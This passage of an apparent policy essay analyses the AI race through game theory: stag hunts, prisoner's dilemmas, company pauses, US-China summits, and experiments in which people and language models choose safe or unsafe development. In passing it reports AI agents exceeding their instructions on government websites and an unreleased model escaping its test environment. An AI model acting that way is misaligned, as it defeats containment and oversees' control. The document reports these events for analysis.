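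Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If AI escaped control after six more generations, the 14-day waits would have delayed this by at most 84 days. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

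The dispute depends on what a company's own project adds to the danger. If a rival a few months behind uses similar methods, a company that stops alone delays a catastrophe by those months and then leaves the choice to the rival. If Anthropic's project is dangerous in its own way, stopping removes a risk that no rival would recreate. Stopping could also achieve more by raising awareness than by removing or delaying the risk itself, since a leading company that gave up its position would provide credible evidence that it believes its own warnings. Rivals might then stop too if the game is a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would take advantage of the stop unless the evidence raised their estimate of the risk enough to change the game.

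Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop alone in one case, if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A company that cared only about winning and surviving would not stop while rivals continued equally dangerous projects, because it would face the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. The promise makes sense only if the company's own project adds to the danger, or if its leaders refuse to be the ones who cause the disaster.

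OpenAI's leaders describe something closer to a stag hunt. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting and hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". Voluntary slowdowns can last in a stag hunt if the companies trust each other, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that rival states, at least, can trust each other in this way. It expects them to refuse any verification scheme that requires them to share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage.

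### Safety frameworks that loosen when rivals race

Companies had written this dependence on rivals into their safety frameworks before 2026. These policies set the safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

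Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. The tenants in Conitzer's duplex reason the same way when they light candles because their neighbor's are already burning. This reasoning rules out chicken, where a company holds back when its rival races because a second racer would make things much worse.

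Holding back unless a rival races is the best policy in a stag hunt, but it can also sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the clauses don't show which of the two games developers are playing. A company that reads such a clause in a competitor's framework learns that its own recklessness may lead the competitor to loosen safeguards too. This discourages recklessness if the company fears a dangerous race, but not if it thinks the danger is small.

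In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped this unilateral promise and separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It kept a commitment to delay development if Anthropic was leading the race and the danger was significant. Restraint hurts the company least in that case, because it can use up its lead without falling behind. The change also weakens any later pledge, since competitors have seen that the company can rewrite its commitments when the race gets closer.

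### What the pauses cost

| Step | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, in June |
| August: OpenAI pauses frontier training | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in early September |
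| Late September to October 1: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A need for additional safeguards | OpenAI resumes training |
| September 28: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November: Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | The run is due to start in January |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the model made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI lacked the computing power to meet demand, so it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This suggests that the pause did not drive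 customers away.

The September pause followed further incidents, in which OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Two days after that report, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Customers would not want an agent that ignores its instructions either, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same decision.

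Anthropic appears to have given up more by delaying. It moved pretraining, the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. But it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do.

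Investors did not visibly punish the delay. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had dipped below the offering price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. Many things affect one morning's trading, but this rise does not support the idea that the market makes every unilateral delay ruinous.

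According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These episodes are evidence of how much a company loses by holding back, though not of what the companies wanted, since they did not choose the restrictions. A few weeks without its best products did not ruin Anthropic's position. By September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. However, OpenAI, its closest rival, also faced restrictions, so Anthropic did not have to hold back entirely alone.

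OpenAI and Anthropic never held back training at the same time. OpenAI had resumed at least a month before Anthropic's postponed run was due to start, and each company attributed its pause to its own safety problems, not to a rival's restraint. So nobody has observed what either would do if it knew that the other had stopped.

### Why a short pause shows little about a long one

A company that is ahead can pause for a few weeks and still finish first. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of winning a race against a rival that never pauses. A six-week pause lowers that chance to 78 percent and cuts the risk from the company's own AI by a fifth. A one-year pause lowers the chance to 20 percent and cuts the risk by four fifths. Neither pause changes the risk from the rival's AI. The payoffs below use the values of victory, defeat and catastrophe from the earlier examples of the three games.

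| Game | Risk at the start | Payoff without a pause | Six-week pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2% | 0.506 | 0.508 | −0.34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.94 |
| Stag hunt | 20% | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.96 |

All three companies gain from a six-week pause but lose from a year-long one. An outsider who saw only the six-week pause could not tell which game the company was in. Even the deadlocked company, which would reject any treaty to stop, slightly prefers a short delay that makes its own product safer.

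The chances in this example are invented, and a company far behind might not be able to spare even six weeks, but the general point does not depend on the numbers. In the first weeks of a pause, a company makes the most urgent repairs and loses little of its lead. Later months bring smaller improvements and give rivals time to overtake it. A company would have to hold back for longer than its lead to show whether it would accept a long pause.

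### Sincere fear or protection from competitors

David Sacks challenged the companies on the day Amodei's September essay appeared. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit instead of the public's. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) approves of the challenge. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge against the November plan. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and block new competitors.

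The circumstances give critics some support. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called in June for the world's leading labs to slow or pause frontier research, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near one trillion dollars. A market leader gains from any rule that keeps competitors in their current order. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged in September that agreement on federal AI rules was almost unimaginable that year, so companies could ask for regulation without much risk of getting it soon. Berkowitz adds that the endorsements may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's push to outlaw the most advanced AI.

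O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative is too disturbing. His claim of sincerity is believable about the employees, most of whom do not decide company strategy. It is weaker evidence about the companies, which can support the same letter for other reasons.

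Companies seeking regulatory capture can also face the same game as companies that sincerely fear AI. Coca-Cola and Pepsi would both earn more if neither cut its price, and AI companies might likewise earn more if none of them had to spend so much on the next model. Each would still gain by racing alone, so they would need a law to hold them all back. The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Such a cartel would be a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, just as a safety agreement would. An advisor to a company would recommend supporting the law whether the company wanted profit or safety, but an advisor to the public would want to know whether the slowdown made AI safer or only more expensive.

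Sacks's test cannot settle the question, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse to slow down alone even if it truly feared a catastrophe. Its rivals would overtake it and the danger would remain. A refusal would rule out only the possibility that the company considers restraint its best choice no matter what its rivals do. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic both took small unilateral steps within three months of the challenge.

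The content of the proposed rules is better evidence. A company seeking protection would want expensive paperwork that newcomers can't afford, a ban on stricter state laws and a shield against lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting most of this. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they obey the rules. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than existing ones would also fall hardest on the leaders.

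Other requests are more convenient for Anthropic. Mandatory audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. Anthropic also wants tougher action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model, and supports export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. These measures may also serve security, so they show only that safety and profit sometimes favor the same policy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record of costly restraint mixed. In his view, the company has sometimes done the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes not, and in some cases circumstances forced its choice. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

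It is harder to tell whether a sincere company is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that the companies don't trust "themselves, or each other" to control what they are building in an unregulated race. Companies' distrust of each other prevents cooperation in a stag hunt, and better verification can reduce it. Their distrust of themselves is closer to the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for penalties. Asking the government for help fits both games, since Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

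A conditional promise would reveal more about the companies' payoffs. Anthropic could announce that it will hold back each new frontier model for 60 days as long as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, with embedded evaluators checking compliance at all three companies. If antitrust law allowed the arrangement, companies in a stag hunt would keep to it without fines. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma might also sign up, but each would have a reason to hide work from its evaluators or to leave once a decisive lead seemed within reach.

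## What is known about the payoffs of the United States and China

American AI companies could agree to slow down, but their agreement would not bind China, so the best advice to a company depends partly on what the two governments want. Neither government has slowed down alone, so nobody has observed how the other would respond. The best evidence is therefore what they have said and done about limits that would bind both.

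### What Washington seems to want

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In the plan, the country with the largest AI industry sets the world's standards and gains economic and military benefits. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to be decisive. Officials who share the plan's view have less reason than he does to think second place would be fatal, and if they also think the danger is small, they are in a deadlock.

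President Trump's remarks fit that description. He has called the companies' warnings a hoax. On the day he received Xi at the White House in September 2026, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets the post as continued opposition to guardrails. In November he told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the prize-and-risk model, suppose a player sees no risk and expects losing to be half as bad as winning is good. That player gets 1 from racing alone, 0.25 from mutual racing, 0 from mutual restraint and −0.5 from holding back alone, and so would refuse a treaty to stop racing even if China's compliance were certain.

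However, the president's opposition to global rules may only reflect doubt that anyone could enforce them. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. Its members evidently think that being first matters a great deal, which makes second place worse and a deadlock less likely.

Export controls are weaker evidence about a government's payoffs than they seem, because it gains by slowing its rival's AI whether or not it would ever slow its own. Changes in the policy are more informative. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. He would be unlikely to allow this if he thought a lead of a few months would determine which country dominates this century, but it makes sense if he sees AI mainly as a market.

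Eleven months later the United States tightened its policy again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips for a data center needs a license if the center provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Commerce Department says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions, and repeats that it wants the world to adopt American technology, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence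 Technology* (2026).

Controls can also change the game by widening the American lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead made it safer for the frontrunner to pause but left the laggard in a prisoner's dilemma. If the controls work, it is therefore safer for Washington to be cautious at home, but it has less reason to believe a Chinese promise of restraint.

### What Beijing seems to want

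Advocates of racing usually assume that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke disputed this in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisors did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government was focused on getting companies to use AI, through its AI+ Initiative, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. A 2024 resolution drafted by Xi and other members of the Politburo, China's top leadership, proposed a system for overseeing AI security. Chinese experts, with government support, also founded a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and it proposed international cooperation against substantial AI risks.

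This is good evidence about China's policy in 2025 but weaker evidence about its payoffs. A government that does not expect AGI soon has had little reason to decide whether it would rather win a race to AGI or prevent one. If its advisors come to expect AGI soon, their estimates of the prize and the danger could both rise, and which game applies would depend on which estimate rises more. Public evidence may also miss a secret program, unless the program is very large.

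Later evidence is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The roadmap is a company's plan, not the state's, but the US government does not run OpenAI either, and few people take that as proof that the United States isn't racing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in 2026 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If the accusation is true, these entities want models near the frontier. But a country would also copy frontier models if it wanted to use AI widely without spending the money needed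 to be first.

*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a dialogue in Tokyo at which a Chinese AI expert said that hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies compete to develop models with immediate practical benefits. Companies can compete in this way for years without either government gaining a decisive lead. The expert's account supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, though one expert speaking to foreigners is weak evidence.

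Xi has spoken more directly about losing control. At the White House in September, he said the two countries have "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Business Times, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Fear of losing control lowers the payoff from racing while the other country holds back, so if Xi means what he says, a stag hunt becomes more likely.

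A prisoner's dilemma remains possible because China is behind. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard slightly behind the leader would sincerely ask for talks and then break the agreement. We cannot tell from Xi's words alone whether his government would do the same. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would be much better evidence.

Chinese commentators received the American calls for a slowdown with some suspicion, as in the Fudan University article on the timing of Anthropic's call. China-US Focus has published the more general complaint that American talk of security is widely seen in China as a cover for containing the country's development. Amodei's plan gives that complaint some support, since it keeps the export controls and leaves authoritarian governments until last. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to slow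 AI development while keeping China behind.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the Beijing summit in May, Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had given the two countries a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

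At the Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports from the White House in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing did not immediately comment, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel the next day. Analysts in the CBS article valued the working groups more than any single result because the groups could keep disputes from escalating.

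An incident channel is useful in every game, since even two deadlocked governments would want to avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. The agreement therefore shows that both governments take accidents seriously, but not that either would hold back. A channel could still help lead to restraint if each side used it to share evidence of danger.

The two sides described the November meeting in Shenzhen differently. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that Trump discussed superintelligence with Xi without defining it. On the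 same day, Trump spoke against global regulation and the new chip rule took effect.

These positions are compatible. A president can oppose rules written by many countries but accept a few that he has negotiated with one, and he can refuse a halt but welcome a ban on the most reckless uses. So the United States may be in a deadlock over stopping AI but in a stag hunt, or even harmony, over a narrower limit, such as a ban on letting AI systems copy themselves across the internet. Until the guardrails are specified, nobody can tell how much restraint they would require.

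Some American analysts doubt that Washington should concentrate on such talks. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, argues that the American focus on catastrophic risk is counterproductive because it lets China win over other nations with a more positive vision of AI. If Drexel is right, safety diplomacy loses the United States some influence even when it fails, though this harm is small compared with the loss of control over AI that the diplomacy is meant to prevent.

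### When each side misreads the other

Two governments can race even though each prefers mutual restraint to winning, because each wrongly believes that the other would rather win. The psychologist Scott Plous called this a *perceptual dilemma*.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) examined how the United States and the Soviet Union perceived the payoffs of the nuclear arms race. Plous surveyed US senators and people who stood in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both countries' political declarations. Players in a prisoner's dilemma share an accurate view of the payoffs, but Plous concluded that the superpowers probably did not. Each seemed to have its own inaccurate view.

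An obvious weakness of the survey is that a senator whose country wants to win the arms race is unlikely to tell a researcher so. The answers of surrogates are even weaker evidence. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also describe themselves as peaceful and their rivals as aggressive. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey about AI, in which American and Chinese officials rank the four outcomes for themselves and then guess the other side's ranking. Even an imperfect survey would show whether each side's guesses match what the other side reports.

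The stag hunt example with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe shows how a misreading can cause a race. In that example, a government should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is determined to race, and that otherwise the rival will hold back. It is then 50 percent sure that the rival will hold back, so it holds back too.

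Then it learns that the rival is building large new data centers. It believes that a determined racer would certainly do this and that a cautious government would do it half the time. The chance that it faces a determined racer rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67 percent. Its confidence in the rival's restraint falls to 33 percent, so it races. But a cautious government that was afraid of being overtaken would have built the data centers too. If the first government had understood this, it would have learned nothing about the rival's aims from the news, and it would still have put the chance that the rival could be reassured at 50 percent.

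Truthful information about the rival's preferences is therefore valuable in a perceptual dilemma. An honest advisor can help its principal just by asking how the principal's conduct looks to the rival government.

A government can also correct its rival's mistake by cooperating first. In a later experiment with a simulated arms race, Plous (1987) compared a strategy that matched whatever the other player did with one that began with unconditional cooperation and matched the other player after that. The cooperative opening won more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who wants mutual restraint has a reason to reciprocate once it sees that the other side isn't trying to win, while a player who wants to win can take advantage of that cooperation.

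The diagnosis of a perceptual dilemma fits part of the AI rivalry. According to China-US Focus, Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a challenge to their system, while Chinese observers see American rules as an attempt to exclude them. But in a perceptual dilemma, both sides must actually prefer mutual restraint. If Trump means what he says about the danger, his government does not prefer a halt, and Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to win are right.

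### What the public wants

Americans are more cautious about AI than their president. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and about 60 percent support for a six-month pause on training the strongest models.

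These figures suggest that most Americans rank mutual restraint above mutual racing, which is evidence against a deadlock. They do not show whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because respondents did not have to say what the United States should do if China continued, or if China had verifiably stopped. Someone who supports a pause in general may oppose one that China ignores.

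In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* summarizes, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Online samples in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. People can also like translation apps and driverless taxis while fearing superintelligence, so the survey does not show that Chinese people would oppose a limit on the most powerful models. It does suggest that a Chinese leader who restricted everyday AI would disappoint more users than an American one would.

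Public opinion affects the game only as far as leaders respond to it. AI has not been American voters' main concern in most elections, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections. The majorities in these polls are better evidence of which policies the public would accept than of what the governments want.

### How talk of a race can start one

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that American companies use this story to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. The story may still be true, but because these companies profit from it, an advisor should look for evidence from people who gain nothing from a race.

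Talk of a race can bring one about by lowering each side's confidence in the other. An American official who hears every week that China is racing may see that confidence fall below 44 percent, and so may a Chinese official who reads the American speeches. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, argues that framing the competition as something to be won makes speed the priority and information sharing politically sensitive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, less openness means cheating goes unnoticed for longer, and a long enough delay in detection turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

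Rhetoric can also change a leader's payoffs directly. Suppose a president has promised victory and will lose support if voters see him hold back, whatever the rival does. This loss of support, h, lowers both R and S. The table applies it to the stag hunt with a 20 percent risk.

| Political cost of restraint (h) | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
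| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −3.1 | Stag hunt | 72% |
| 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −3.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.8 | −4.6 | Deadlock | No level is enough |

The technology and the rival are the same in every row. The leader began in a stag hunt, but his own rhetoric has put him in a deadlock, so he would now reject a treaty he would once have signed. The country is still in a stag hunt because the political cost falls on the leader, not the people he governs. An advisor to the country would recommend the treaty, while an advisor to the leader could truthfully recommend refusing it. The leader's advisor could also suggest lowering h, for example by presenting the treaty as a victory because it stops China's program.

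In the original stag hunt, a government loses almost as much by wrongly trusting its rival as by wrongly racing against it, so neither an alarmist nor a complacent view of China is safe when the evidence is thin. The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described a Chinese government whose advisors did not expect AGI soon, and a year later Xi was discussing superintelligence with Trump.

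## Experiments and simulations of AI races

Researchers can set the payoffs of a small race and watch what people or AI models do in it, whereas they can't rerun the rivalry between the United States and China with different payoffs. Such an experiment shows how players behave in a given game, for example whether they hold back when an honest advisor would tell them to. Because the researchers chose the payoffs, it doesn't show which game real companies and governments are in.

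### A deadlock that becomes a dilemma

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

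Depending on the group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

Players also earned points in every round: 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival (T), 2 when both chose Unsafe (P), 1 when both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival (S). Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these payoffs form a deadlock, since both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. The risk of a setback can change this over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe share the prize and earn 1 point in each of nine rounds, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two players who always choose Unsafe each expect (50 + 18) × (1 − risk). This is less than 59 when the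 risk is above 9/68, or about 13 percent, so both players would then prefer that both choose Safe.

By the same arithmetic, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe expects 121.6 × (1 − risk), and the rival gets 5.4.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No level is enough |
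| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

A maximum risk between 13 and 51 percent would have made the race a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played at that level.

These totals apply to players who make the same choice in every round, but varying choices offers a less risky way to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, doing so carries only a 10 percent risk, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. In their model with four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at 90 percent is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

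### How people and models responded to the danger

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time both when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at the higher risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

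In the 10 percent group the figure was 64 percent, and the difference from each of the other groups is just large enough to be statistically significant. But the researchers added this group later, after participants had not behaved as the model predicted. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The risk level has no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex. Participants' risk preferences, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behavior either.

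People in the 90 percent group took the dangerous option more than half the time, although two players who always did so could expect about 7 points each instead of 59. All of them had passed a test on the rules, and the screen showed their risk in every round. But they stood to lose only a few pounds, and people might be more careful if they were risking a catastrophe.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, next to the human rates from the second round on.

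| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22 and 33 percent of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Based on the totals, two identical players should do much the same, racing in the deadlock at 10 percent risk and holding back in the stag hunt at 90 percent.

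GPT-5.4 nano comes closest to the human average, but that alone doesn't make it a good substitute for people. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 760 sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's sequences fell into three. A simulated race between copies of one model would miss much of the variety among human players.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers changed the story around the same game. The stronger models may do better, but the study did not test them this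 way.

Instructions had a far larger effect than risk did. When the prompt described the company's executive as bold instead of cautious, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model. So a company that delegates its decisions to such a model can make it race or hold back by changing one sentence, and a rival that knows only which model the company uses can predict little about the company's behavior.

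### Copying the rival and falling behind

Players responded much more clearly to each other than to the danger. In the simpler regressions of Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had just done so. This fits earlier experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which many people start with one move and then copy the other player.

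When players like these can see their rival's conduct, restraint encourages more restraint, and one reckless round can set off a series of them. The rival's conduct matters more for some models than for others. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information contributed to predicting a player's next choice. The rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5 nano.

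The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.11). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns while exploring the data and that the regressions cannot establish causes.

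The rules also gave the player in second place a reason to gamble, since only winners could suffer a setback. A company that loses an AI race would not be protected from a catastrophe caused by the winner. A laggard can still be tempted to gamble when the danger is shared, as in the earlier model of a frontrunner and a laggard, but this experiment does not test that case.

In races with three to five players, it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a player there. Without any description of an executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often make them tend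 to end up in front, rather than because of how leaders feel about risk.

### Whether models recognize the game

An advisor has to work out which game its principal is in before it can give good advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations to test whether language models can identify the game and what they recommend.

The researchers started with about 1,600 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties with interacting choices, and matched each one to any of six games that could plausibly describe it. It then wrote a story for each match and removed the weaker ones in a second round of checks. The stories include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces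 the same choice. The stories describe the outcomes in words, without numbers or game theory terms.
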